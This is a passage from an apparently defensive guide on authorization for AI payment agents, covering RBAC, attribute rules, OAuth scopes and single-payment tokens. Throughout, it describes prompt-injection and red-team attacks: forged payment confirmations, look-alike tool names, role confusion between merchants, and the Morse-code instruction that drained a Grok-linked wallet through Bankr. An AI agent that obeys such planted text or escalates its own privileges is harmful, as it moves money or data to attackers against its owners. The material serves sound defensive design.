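Matching the record to the logged-in user is too strict for some businesses. Auth0's *How Fine-Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* gives the example of an administrator who needs access to every user's profile. The clerk at the invoice-paying company similarly needs to open suppliers' records, such as the cleaning firm's, so a rule that callers may open only their own records would block all the clerk's work. The server has to check for a permission that links the clerk's company to the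 specific supplier. If the accounting software serves many companies, supplier 118 may belong to the clerk's company and supplier 119 to a different one.

Developers sometimes expect a tool's design to limit which records an agent can reach. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that the security company built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code product for making agents. The researchers gave it an action called "get item" instead of "get items", so that each customer could see only one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the action repeatedly and returned the credit card details in each. Each call fetched only one record, but nothing checked whether that record belonged to the customer asking.

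### Changing the price of a trip

Tenable's agent could also update reservations, so that customers could change their dates or add a guest. The same permission let it edit the price field. When the researchers asked the agent to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0, it did. The test used made-up customers and card numbers. A real company would have lost money only if its billing system had used the altered price without checking it.

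The server in such a case checks that the caller may update the reservation but not which parts of it. The usual cause is mass assignment, in which code copies every field in a request into the stored record. A10 Networks' *Broken Object Property Level Authorization* gives the example of a host who adds a total price to a booking request and overcharges the guest. On an ordinary website, the flaw can go unnoticed for years because the form shows only the harmless fields, and an attacker has to construct a request by hand to reach the others. An agent makes the attack much easier because the tool's description lists the field names, and an attacker can use plain English to get the model to construct the request.

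The 2023 list combines this flaw with its counterpart, in which an API returns more fields than the caller needs. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes OWASP's explanation that both come from the same missing check on individual fields. Tenable's agent had both flaws. Its lookup returned a stored card number, which a customer who wants a trip summary doesn't need.

To fix the update, the server keeps a list of the fields that each kind of caller may write and refuses any request that contains others. Some software silently drops the extra fields instead, which also protects the record, but a refusal leaves a log entry that somebody can investigate. Tenable recommends restructuring or splitting the data store where necessary, which for this agent would mean storing dates and prices separately. A stronger remedy for prices is to have the server calculate them from its own rates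 and the dates of the stay, so that no request needs to contain a price.

### A ticket without a payment

A server can check the caller, the record and the fields and still carry out a step too early. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026), a researcher at the security company Akamai, demonstrates an attack on a fictional AI travel agent called Varda, which can search for flights, take payment and issue bookings. Varda's instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record.

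The attacker infers this rule from Varda's refusals. The attacker then makes one genuine booking and asks Varda for the payment tool's output, which reveals the format of a payment confirmation. For the target flight, priced at $602.24, the attacker writes a fake confirmation in that format, followed by a fake reply from Varda acknowledging it. The model finds what looks like a payment in the conversation and calls the booking tool. The booking server receives a valid flight offer and a transaction number in the right format, and issues the ticket.

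Amit names no model and gives no success rate, so the demonstration explains how the attack works but not how often it would succeed. The server's flaw does not depend on the model, though, because any caller who sent a made-up transaction number in the right format would have got a ticket.

This flaw does not fit neatly into OWASP's list. The 2023 edition added a class for sensitive business flows, but that class mainly concerns bots that overuse a legitimate process, for example by buying all the tickets to a concert. Varda's booking server, by contrast, never checks that the previous step took place.

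Amit's fix is to have the booking server look up the transaction number in the payments database before it issues a ticket. Checking that the number exists is not enough, because a customer who has paid $40 for a short flight holds a genuine transaction number and could present it for the $602.24 flight or use it twice. The server should confirm that the payment succeeded, came from this customer, covers this offer at this price, and has not already been used for another booking. It should also mark the payment as used in the same database operation that issues the ticket. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check.

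A cleaner design gives each purchase an order number and has the server record the order's progress from quoted to paid to ticketed. Only the payment service can mark an order as paid. The model then has no transaction number to pass along, and a forged confirmation in the conversation does not change the database.

Amit also recommends monitoring software, which Akamai sells, to watch the conversation for probing and forged tool results. This might expose an attacker early, but only if the software detects the attack, whereas the database lookup works even when nobody suspects anything.

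### Why "verify identity first" is not an authorization check

Varda's correct rule about payment and Tenable's restrictions on its agent were both in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model. Writing "verify identity first" there may make the agent behave better, but it does not let the server check whether the model complied. The server receives the same `get_payment_methods` call whether the model verified the customer, skipped the step, or was misled by a false claim that verification had already happened.

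The model also has little it can use to verify a customer's identity. It can ask for a date of birth and compare the answer with a record, but anyone who has stolen the date of birth will pass. If it looks for a note that the customer has been verified, an attacker can write such a note, just as Varda's attacker wrote a payment confirmation. If the customer has already logged in, the server has their identity in the session, which is more reliable than the model's guess.

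Instructions also produce uneven results. Debi and colleagues found that similar prompts obtained another user's data only some of the time. Louck and colleagues ran the card lookup attack 20 times on each of eight models, using the same generic shopping instructions. Mistral Large 3 made the forbidden lookup every time and GLM-5.2 never did. A server-side check would protect users of all eight models.

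Putting the rule in the prompt can even help an attacker. Varda's refusals revealed that it required a payment on record, so the attacker knew what to forge. If the server enforces the rule, the rule can be public, because knowing that the server checks the payments database does not help anyone add a payment to it.

A developer can find out whether a server enforces a rule by sending the forbidden request directly to a test copy of the server, using the agent's credential but not the model. If the server accepts the request, the company has no authorization check for it, whatever the prompt contains. The instruction can still stay in the prompt, because it will reduce the number of calls the server has to refuse and let the agent explain to honest customers why they need to log in.

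### When several merchants share one service

Many merchants rent their payment software from a platform that also serves their competitors. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined how this arrangement can go wrong under AP2. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so they built a testbed and demonstrated the attacks on it.

In one scenario, a camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same platform. The shopping agents, the merchants' agents and the credentials provider all reach their tools through one shared layer. Merchants can run tool servers on this layer, and the competitor does. The attack has two steps.

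1. **A look-alike tool name.** The competitor registers a tool under nearly the same name as the one that supplies price quotes. The shopping agent looks for tool names on every connected server, and nothing specifies which server owns a name, so some requests for quotes go to the competitor. It returns correct prices and nobody notices anything wrong. But each request includes the transaction and cart identifiers, the amounts, and a reference to the credentials provider's service.
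2. **A mistaken role.** The competitor uses a live transaction identifier to call tools that are reserved for the credentials provider. The provider authorizes calls by the connection they arrive on. A merchant's connection looks legitimate, so the provider carries out the operation without establishing that the caller is only a merchant.

The second step is broken function-level authorization, which Wallarm's *API5:2023 Broken Function Level Authorization* describes as users reaching functions they are not authorized to use and calls "Easy to explain, but difficult to avoid." At best, the connection shows which business is calling, but not whether that business is authorized to release a payment credential.

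To prevent the name collision, Aviv and colleagues have the shopping agent pin each tool to one server at the start of the session and reject duplicates, so nobody can redirect the name partway through a purchase. To prevent the role confusion, they require every call to carry a signature over the caller's identity and role and the transaction identifier, and the provider bases its decision on that signature. The provider's reserved tools also require a token issued to one caller for one transaction.

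Either repair would stop this attack, because the competitor needs both the identifier and the mistaken role. The role check matters more, because transaction identifiers can also leak through logs, error messages or a careless employee, and a provider that checks roles properly loses nothing when they do.

A related attack needs no look-alike tool. A credentials provider that serves many merchants keeps its past approvals and the payment tokens it issued in one shared database. It indexes each entry by token and transaction reference, but not by merchant. A small merchant on the platform collects transaction references during its own checkouts and submits them to the provider over its own valid connection. The provider returns the token from each matching approval, and one of those tokens belongs to a rival merchant's customer. This is the card lookup flaw again, but between companies. Engineers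 call it a failure of tenant isolation, where a tenant is one of the companies sharing a system.

The fix is to record the tenant in every entry and return an entry only to a caller logged in as that tenant. As with the customer's email address, the server must take the tenant from the login and never from an argument. Aviv and colleagues also derive each token from a tenant-specific key, and they want the audit log to identify the merchant responsible. In both of these attacks, the log records only the platform, so an investigator could not tell which merchant made the call.

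Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' systems may not fail as their testbed did, but their results suggest where a company should look. They ran a security scanner five times on the version with shared tools. The part that reads source code found the role confusion every time but never the name collision. The part that compares different parties' tool definitions found both every time, and the part that attacks a running copy found neither. A company that reviews only its own server's code could easily miss a collision, because each server can look correct in isolation.

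### Rebuilding the supplier example

The invoice-paying company could have built `create_payment` in a way that contains most of these flaws:

```
create_payment(company_id, supplier_id, account_number, amount, status)
    check that the API key is valid
    save the payment exactly as sent
```

The server takes the company from the request, so a caller could name another company and debit its account. It also takes the payee's account number from the request, so a misled agent can pay a thief without changing the supplier's record. A caller who sets the status to "approved" skips `approve_payment`. Because nothing connects the payment to an invoice, the agent can pay the same bill twice.

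A sound version leaves almost nothing for the model to fill in:

```
create_payment(invoice_id)
    company  = the company that this login belongs to
    refuse unless the caller's role includes creating payments
    invoice  = this company's invoice with that number, or refuse
    supplier = the approved supplier on the invoice, or refuse
    refuse if a payment for this invoice already exists
    refuse if the amount exceeds the payment cap or the daily cap
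    save a payment to the supplier's account on file,
        with the status "awaiting approval"
```

The model now supplies only an invoice number. A wrong number can make the company pay the wrong bill, but the money still goes to an approved supplier. If a fraudster sends a false invoice for €1,400 in the cleaning firm's name, the company may pay it, but the real cleaning firm receives the money and can return it.

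This protection depends on the account number on file, which makes `update_supplier` the more dangerous of the two functions. The weak version is a plain case of mass assignment:

```
update_supplier(supplier_id, fields)
    check that the API key is valid
    write every field in the request to the supplier's record
```

The sound version checks the operation, the record and the fields:

```
update_supplier(supplier_id, fields)
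    company  = the company that this login belongs to
    refuse unless the caller's role includes editing suppliers
    supplier = this company's supplier with that number, or refuse
    refuse if the request contains any field other than
        delivery notes or preferred language
    save the change and record who made it
```

The permitted fields exclude the phone number and email address as well as the bank account. If the agent could edit the phone number that the company calls to confirm new bank details, a fraudster could have the agent change it, send notice of a new bank a month later, and answer the confirmation call.

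The company still needs a way to record a genuine change of bank. A separate function, `propose_bank_change`, can store the new account number as a proposal that no payment uses until an authorized person approves it. The agent can still read the notice, fill in the proposal and attach the invoice, which is most of the clerical work.

The remaining gap is between preparing a payment and releasing it. Suppose the agent prepares a payment on Monday, the supplier's account number changes on Tuesday, and an approver releases the payment on Wednesday. If the server looks up the account number only when it sends the money, the payment goes to an account the approver never saw. The server should save the account number with the payment on Monday and show it to the approver, and `approve_payment` should block the payment if the number on file has changed since.

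## Roles and permissions for payment agents

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took about 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, without ever having the wallet's private key. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the units at $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr, a service that trades and sends crypto on written instructions, had created the wallet. It automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer tools. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker then posted a message to Grok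 in Morse code. Grok decoded it and publicly replied in plain English with an instruction to transfer the DRB, tagging Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

Bankr's developer said that about 80 percent of the money was returned. According to BeInCrypto, a group from the DRB community calls the case outright theft and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. The Morse code message is no longer online, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of the steps with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

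### Who could grant a privilege, and what counted as an order

Bankr treated possession of the membership token as permission to transfer. On a public blockchain, anyone can ordinarily send a token to any address without the recipient's approval, so a stranger could raise the wallet's privileges by sending it the token. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, which summarizes an analysis by the security firm SlowMist, also criticizes Bankr for granting high-risk permissions to anyone who activated a membership. Such an upgrade should require confirmation from the wallet's owner. Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI who could have confirmed it, which is a good reason not to let such a wallet send anything.

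The other failure was that Bankr's bot accepted a reply from Grok's account as an order. The reply did come from that account, but Grok often repeats, translates or summarizes what strangers give it, so its posts don't show who wanted the bot to act. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the block disappeared when Bankr rewrote the agent. Bankr has since restored the block in a stricter form, and account owners can now switch off orders from X replies.

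Either repair would probably have stopped the theft. The block protects only one account, and an attacker could try the same trick through another chatbot that has a wallet. Control over privileges protects every wallet except those whose owners enabled transfers.

A spending limit would have helped however the order arrived. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At that rate, moving $174,000 would take almost a year.

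### The role-based model

Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns users to those roles, and users can get permissions only through their roles. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) point out that banks, hospitals and cloud providers already use RBAC, while agent frameworks such as CrewAI did not yet include it at the time.

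The formal model has four sets. *U* contains the users, which here means people and agents. *R* contains the roles. *P* contains the permissions, each a pair of an operation and an object, such as "create a payment" and "this company's invoices". *S* contains the sessions, and each session belongs to one user, who chooses which of their roles to activate in it. Two relations connect the sets:

```
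UA ⊆ U × R      which users have which roles
PA ⊆ P × R      which roles carry which permissions

roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }
perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }
```

The server allows a request in session *s* only if the operation and object it names form a pair in perms(*s*).

In this notation, the gift of a membership token added an entry to *UA*. A sound system requires a permission for that change and grants it only to an administrator's role. No agent that reads text from outsiders should have that role.

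A role hierarchy avoids repeating the same permissions across roles. If role *a* stands above role *b*, then *a* inherits all of *b*'s permissions, and perms(*s*) also includes those of every role below an active one. A hierarchy that copies the company's organization chart puts the manager's role above the clerk's. If clerks prepare payments and managers approve them, a manager can then do both.

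Separation of duty is a constraint on *UA* that rules this out. The company names a set *C* of conflicting roles, for example preparer and approver, and requires that no user have more than one of them, counting inherited roles:

```
for every user u:   | { r ∈ C : u has r } | ≤ 1
```

This is the static form. The dynamic form lets a user have both roles but not activate them in the same session. It suits a small office where the same person prepares some payments and approves others, but it is too weak for an agent, which can close one session and open another within a second. Where people need both roles, the company can add a rule that whoever prepared a payment may not approve it.

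### A role table for the supplier company

In the invoice-paying company, `approve_payment` has so far both recorded the decision and sent the transfer to the bank. In the table below, a new function, `release_payment`, sends the transfer instead. The table also adds `confirm_bank_change`, which replaces the account number on file with the proposed one.

| Role | Calls it permits | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
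| Reader | `list_invoices`, `get_supplier` | Anyone who answers questions about bills |
| Preparer | The reader's calls, `create_payment`, `propose_bank_change` | The invoice agent |
| Supplier-record editor | The reader's calls, `update_supplier`, `confirm_bank_change` | A purchasing clerk |
| Approver | The reader's calls, `approve_payment` | The owner |
| Releaser | `release_payment` | A small program without a language model |

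No user may have more than one of the last four roles. An editor who could also approve payments could enter their own account number and then approve a transfer to it. The releaser only has to check that an approval exists and pass the payment on, so it doesn't inherit the reader's calls and never receives invoice text.

When the agent is a preparer, a notice of new bank details can't change the supplier's record by itself. Even if the agent believes the notice, the server refuses `update_supplier` and `confirm_bank_change`, and the agent can at most file a proposal for the clerk. An invoice containing instructions to approve its own payment or release it immediately also fails, even if the agent follows them. Anything resembling the membership token fails too, because the preparer's role includes no permissions over *UA*.

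Other attacks remain possible. If someone submits a false invoice for €1,400 in the cleaning firm's name, the agent will still prepare a payment for the owner to approve, because that is its role. The agent can also read supplier records, so a manipulated agent could disclose account numbers if it had a way to send them out. A fraudster can still try to fool the clerk, who now decides about the new bank.

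All this depends on the agent having its own identity. If it runs under the owner's login, it gets the owner's approver role and can approve payments. A partial remedy is for software to open a session for the owner with only the reader role active and run the agent in it. The software must also prevent the agent from activating other roles, or the agent could regain the power to approve payments.

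### Why two copies of one model make a weak separation

A company might give the approver's role to a second agent, which would formally satisfy the constraint because the two agents are different users. But the constraint is only useful if the two parties are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Suppose the preparing agent accepts 2 in 100 manipulated invoices. If the approving agent has the same failure rate and its failures are unrelated to the first agent's, 4 in 10,000 get past both. But if both agents run the same model and read the same invoice, they will tend to fail on the same ones. If the approving agent accepts even half of the manipulated invoices that the preparing agent accepted, 1 in 100 gets past both, which is 25 times as many.

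Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated checker use a different prompt, persona or model from the agent it checks, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. They give no measurements of how much this helps. A new prompt seems the weakest of the three, because the false statement is still in the invoice. A different model should help more against commands than against false facts, because false facts worked on models from many companies in the tests of Google's shopping agent.

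Giving the approving agent different evidence would help more. If it received only the stored account number, the purchase order and the supplier's past payments, it would never read the fraudster's text. Ordinary code could do most of the checking against these records, which would leave the second agent little to do.

The same concern applies to agents that nobody thinks of as a pair. *UA* may show sensible roles for a purchasing agent that edits supplier records and an accounting agent that pays suppliers. But an attacker who can email both agents can redirect a payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents in a company can combine in this way, to find such combinations at the design stage. A company can do a simple version of this analysis by hand by listing every agent that the same outsider can write to, adding up their permissions,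 and asking whether one person should have them all.

### What a role leaves out

The preparer's role permits payments for the company's invoices but doesn't restrict them by amount, payee or the job the employee asked for. If an employee asks the agent to pay only the cleaning firm, a misled agent could prepare payments for all the invoices waiting that week without exceeding its role.

Access tokens have the same limitation under OAuth, the standard most services use to give an app limited access to a user's account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope can permit the operation "transfer" but cannot specify "transfer $100 to Bob". *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorize each call.

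The company could try to fill the gap with more roles, such as "preparer for the cleaning firm, up to €500". It would need one role for each combination of supplier and amount band. With four bands, that means 12 roles for three suppliers and 1,200 for 300 suppliers, and somebody has to keep them all correct.

Roles also don't take earlier actions into account. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that passes the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both buy the item, so the user ends up with two even though neither agent exceeded its permissions. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already bought or reserved.

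A role works best as an outer limit, with narrower permissions inside it for each task. In Del Rosario and colleagues' example, an agent in a "data reader" role can't write or send anything, even if its plan includes such a step. Within the role, each step gets only the tool it needs, so an agent can't send an email while it is adding up a total. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds a list of permissions that must never be granted together, which amounts to separation of duty for a single task.

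### Rules about amounts, payees and records

Attribute-based access control decides on the facts of each request instead of the role alone. The facts can concern the agent, the action, the object or the circumstances. A role then becomes one attribute among several. For the supplier company, a rule might read:

```
allow create_payment(invoice_id) if
    agent.role = preparer
    and invoice.supplier is one the employee named for this task
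    and invoice.amount ≤ €2,000
    and no proposed bank change is pending for that supplier
otherwise send to a person
```

The role table could not express any of the last three conditions.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to enforce rules of this kind. A small client sits between the agent and its tools and forwards each call to a central server, which allows it, denies it or sends it for review. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's arguments and target addresses, and earlier events in the session. For example, a rule can block payments after the agent has read a file from an unknown sender. Integration takes about ten lines of code, and users can create rules in a visual editor instead of writing them in a special language.

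AgentGuard can also use a language model to judge calls. This is safer for blocking calls than for permitting them, because an attacker may be able to influence that model too. AgentGuard shows that such rules can be fairly easy to install, but Luo and colleagues only compare its features with those of other systems and report no tests against attacks or measurements of delay.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to records instead of tools. A permission pairs an action with a place in a tree of resources, and permission for a branch covers everything below it. For example, permission to read a calendar's entries for 2026 includes permission to read those for June 2026. For the company, the tree might run from suppliers to invoices to payments.

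Every application supplies a function that uses a call's actual arguments to determine which permissions it needs. For each action, AC4A then removes the resources covered by granted permissions from the list of resources needed. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Suppose a `list_invoices` call requests the invoices of all three suppliers, but the agent may read only those of the cleaning firm and the stationer. The web host's invoices remain on the list, so AC4A refuses the call and can report the missing permission to the user.

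Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a trip-booking task that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and could not add events. It could search for flights, but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. Its request for the credit card then failed because nobody had granted access to it. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and published no success rates or timings, so the demonstration shows only that the mechanism works as designed.

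AC4A cannot directly express "checkout under $200", which is a serious gap for payments. A developer would have to define checkout and checkout under $200 as two separate resources. Permissions also last until somebody removes them. If the user lets the agent prepare a payment to a cleaning firm this week and forgets to withdraw the permission, an attacker can exploit it next week with a false invoice. Attribute-based rules can easily limit the amount, and single-use permissions would prevent this reuse, though Sharma and Grossman leave open who should decide when a permission expires.

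AC4A has several settings for what happens after it refuses an agent's request. In the most permissive, YOLO, a language model works out which permissions were missing and grants them, and the agent tries again. The AC4A paper calls this setting "not secure at all" beyond the log it leaves. It repeats Bankr's first mistake, because whoever controls the agent's requests can in effect raise its privileges.

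### Permissions fitted to a plan

Somebody still has to choose the permissions for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice for services that use OAuth scopes. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls and asks the user to grant any that are missing. It then checks every call against what the user granted, and it keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

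The calculation is necessary because several scopes often permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 available calls. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, normally the number of calls it permits, and solves

```
minimize    Σ cost(v) · x(v)          x(v) = 1 if scope v is chosen, else 0
subject to  for each planned call, at least one chosen scope permits it
```

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result. Suppose an accounting service has a scope for reading invoices that permits three calls, another for reading suppliers that also permits three, and a "bookkeeping" scope that permits four and covers both needs. The call counts of the two narrow scopes add up to six, while bookkeeping has four, so MiniScope picks bookkeeping.

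Choosing the lower-cost set of calls could be a bad choice for a payment system. If one of the four bookkeeping calls is `update_supplier`, that set lets a fraudster redirect money. Zhu and colleagues allow other cost models, and a company should use one that gives a call that can move money or change a payee more weight than any number of harmless reads.

MiniScope's tests cover ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, but none that makes payments. A language model wrote the user requests. MiniScope's checks added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. Tasks across several applications took about 5.2 seconds instead of 4.9, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions, which also cost about $0.06 more per request. Language models also chose permissions less accurately than MiniScope. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open-weight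 models in 20 to 34 percent. When commercial models made errors, they usually granted more permissions than necessary.

The researchers also found that six connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions but requested permission to change and delete email. Its scopes covered 50 API calls when 32 would have been enough. These products came from large developers with security teams, so a small company setting an invoice agent's permissions by hand is unlikely to do better.

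MiniScope would catch one version of the bank-details attack. If the notice leads the agent to add `update_supplier` to its plan, the employee sees a request for permission to edit supplier records, which is odd when they only asked the agent to pay some bills. An employee who had already clicked "always allow" for that scope would not see the request. MiniScope also does not protect against misuse within a granted scope, such as the same call with a different payee or amount, and most payment fraud would take that form.

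Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent first look for a plan that works within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds none. Agents don't reliably do this unprompted. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that they often pick a more powerful tool than the task needs, and that further training can reduce this habit without hurting performance.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. One plan might need every record of one supplier, and another might need one field from every supplier's records, so neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases through its cost model and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs in that model therefore makes a policy decision.

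### Why correct policies are hard to write

All of these systems enforce whatever rules they receive, including wrong ones. Sharma and Grossman consider AC4A's most significant practical limitation to be that someone must write and maintain the functions that connect calls to resources. If such a function lists only January's events for a call that also reads events in February, AC4A will allow the call for an agent that only has permission for January. An error in the other direction blocks legitimate work, but it is easier to notice because users complain.

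Much of what a company wants from its agent is also hard to state as a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) separates objective policies from subjective ones. Software can check "never send money to account 183509", but "never send money to people I don't like" needs interpretation. "Pay only genuine invoices" is also subjective. The company can replace it with a rule that software can check, such as requiring each invoice to match an open purchase order with the same supplier for the same amount. This will block some honest invoices, such as one for an emergency call-out that nobody ordered in advance, and a person has to deal with those.

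Even an objective rule needs data to check. Hua and colleagues built software that looks for broken rules in the records of an agent's tool calls. Across three benchmarks, it found at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. When they changed the agents to record authorizations and security-relevant actions as structured data, that figure rose to 79.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. The software checked the records after the agents had acted, but a permission check before a payment also needs structured data. If the employee's choice of supplier exists only as a sentence in the chat, a check of the rule about "suppliers named for this task" has nothing to compare the invoice with.

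Even when a policy is correct, the credential issued under it can allow too much. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this accurately, but the system issues a credential that specifies only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang therefore require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the policy allows. If the company's policy allows an agent to pay a specific €1,400 invoice, the credential the bank receives must not allow the agent to create other payments.

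Bankr lost a correct rule when it rewrote its agent. Keeping permissions in a separate store, outside the agent's code, and repeating the tests with forbidden requests after every rewrite both make this less likely.

A language model can write a first draft of the rules, provided it works from the company's own instructions and never from the invoices. In MiniScope's comparison, models usually granted enough permissions to do the job and often more, so a person should review the draft mainly for permissions that could be removed.

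### Do tight permissions make agents less useful?

Agents are useful because they can handle requests nobody planned for, but any fixed set of permissions rules out some of those requests. For example, an invoice agent that can only prepare payments cannot correct a misspelled street name in a supplier's address, even when an employee asks it to. If refusals and permission prompts become a nuisance, people grant the agent every permission at once, which removes the protection.

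Narrow permissions have a large measured benefit. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that compared broad credentials with three kinds of scoped ones after agents had been exposed to attack text. Of the sampled requests that fell outside the task, 1,649 were executed under the broad credentials and none under the scoped ones. This result applies to actions and records outside the permitted set, not to misuse within it. A smaller test on AgentDojo also found low utility, which could be due to the restrictions or to the agents themselves.

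Of the burdens that permission controls impose, users notice confirmation prompts most. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One simulated user, played by a language model, had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each type of call. The study included no real people, who might tire of the prompts sooner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should report wrongly refused requests, user burden and delay alongside the share of attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do so.

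How much usefulness a company loses by restricting its agent depends on the job. Paying known suppliers is repetitive, so a company with three suppliers has no reason to leave its list of permitted recipients off. The agent can still do the paperwork for exceptions through functions such as `propose_bank_change`, and the misspelled street name can go to the clerk as a proposal too. A shopping agent or a crypto wallet is harder to restrict because its owner often wants to pay somebody new. Bankr's current defaults reflect this, with the $500 limits on and the list of permitted recipients off until the owner enables it.

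## Credentials and delegated authority

An agent claims its role by presenting a credential, and anyone who copies that credential can usually claim the same role. A company therefore has to decide which credentials its agent should hold, as well as what the agent may do. It could give the agent the owner's banking password, or give it no credentials and have a separate program make each payment.

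| What the agent holds | What a misled agent could do | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's password | Anything the owner's login allows | The same, and perhaps lock the owner out |
| A long-lived API key | Anything the key permits, until somebody cancels it | The same, from any computer |
| A token for "payments" | Pay anyone, up to the account's limits, until the token expires | The same, unless the token only works with the agent's private key |
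| A token for one payment | Make that payment too early, or twice if the server allows it | Trigger the same payment to the same payee |
| A virtual card with limits | Buy the wrong thing within the limits | Spend whatever the limits still allow |
| Nothing, because a custodian pays | Ask the custodian for a wrong payment | Nothing, without also deceiving the custodian |

Giving an agent the owner's password is the worst choice because the bank can't tell the two apart, so the bank can't set a lower limit for the agent or record which of them made a payment. To withdraw the agent's access, the owner has to change the password.

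An API key at least belongs to the agent, so the company can restrict or cancel it separately. But many keys stay valid until somebody replaces them, and copies pile up in configuration files and logs, where a thief can find and use them months later.

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for limited use, for example up to €60 at one merchant before Friday. The issuer checks the limits when the merchant charges the card, so they apply regardless of what the model has read. This suits shopping agents, which often have to enter card details on websites. But if a false claim about stock steers the agent from a €40 pair of shoes to a €55 pair at the same shop, the charge is within the limits and goes through. Virtual cards also don't work for suppliers who only take bank transfers, so the company needs some kind of token to pay them.

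### How an agent gets a token

Under OAuth, an application gets a token without learning the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure for tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. The procedure runs as follows when the invoice agent's application first connects to a payment server.

1. The application calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the application to the authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens. The reply should also name the scope that the call needs.
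2. The application looks up the authorization server's details and records its exact name.
3. The application makes up a random secret and opens the owner's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a hash of the secret (a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original), the scope, and the address of the payment server.
4. The owner logs in and sees what the application wants. Only the authorization server receives the password.
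5. If the owner agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a short code. If the reply names its sender, the application checks the name against the one it recorded. Otherwise a dishonest authorization server could trick it into handing over a code from an honest one.
6. The application sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which returns an access token. Somebody who intercepted only the code could not redeem it. This use of a secret and its hash is known as PKCE.
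7. The application attaches the token to every request, and the payment server checks it each time.

The application can add the token after the model has produced the tool call, so the token never needs to appear in the conversation. If it did, a manipulated invoice could get the model to copy the token into an email.

### A token for one payment of €1,200

If the scope in this procedure is "payments", the owner's consent covers every payee and every amount. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, fills this gap with the `authorization_details` parameter, in which an application specifies the exact permissions it is requesting.

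Suppose the web host's annual bill of €1,200 is due, and the company lets the agent's application pay it through the bank's API. In simplified form, the application asks the bank's authorization server for this:

```
type:              payment_initiation
actions:           initiate
locations:         the bank's payment API
instructedAmount:  1200.00 EUR
creditorName:      the web host
creditorAccount:   the web host's account number on file
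reference:         invoice 2291
```

The authorization server must reject any request containing a type or field it does not support. Otherwise, it shows the owner the payee and amount and requests consent. An ordinary request travels through the browser, where somebody could alter it, so the application should send the details directly to the authorization server and pass only a reference through the browser.

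If the owner agrees, the authorization server issues a token with roughly these contents:

```
sub (on whose behalf):   the owner
act (who is acting):     the invoice agent
aud (where it works):    the bank's payment API
exp (when it expires):   in ten minutes
cnf (whose key):         a fingerprint of the application's public key
authorization_details:   the payment described above
```

The payment API then compares the transfer it receives with the one in the token. It refuses a transfer of €1,300 or one to a different account, regardless of what the model has read.

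Some of the protection depends on how the bank builds its API. The example token in RFC 9396 lasts an hour, and the format does not limit it to a single use. If the API accepted it repeatedly, a misled agent could pay the web host eight times before reaching the company's daily cap of €10,000. The API should therefore mark the token as spent when it accepts the first payment.

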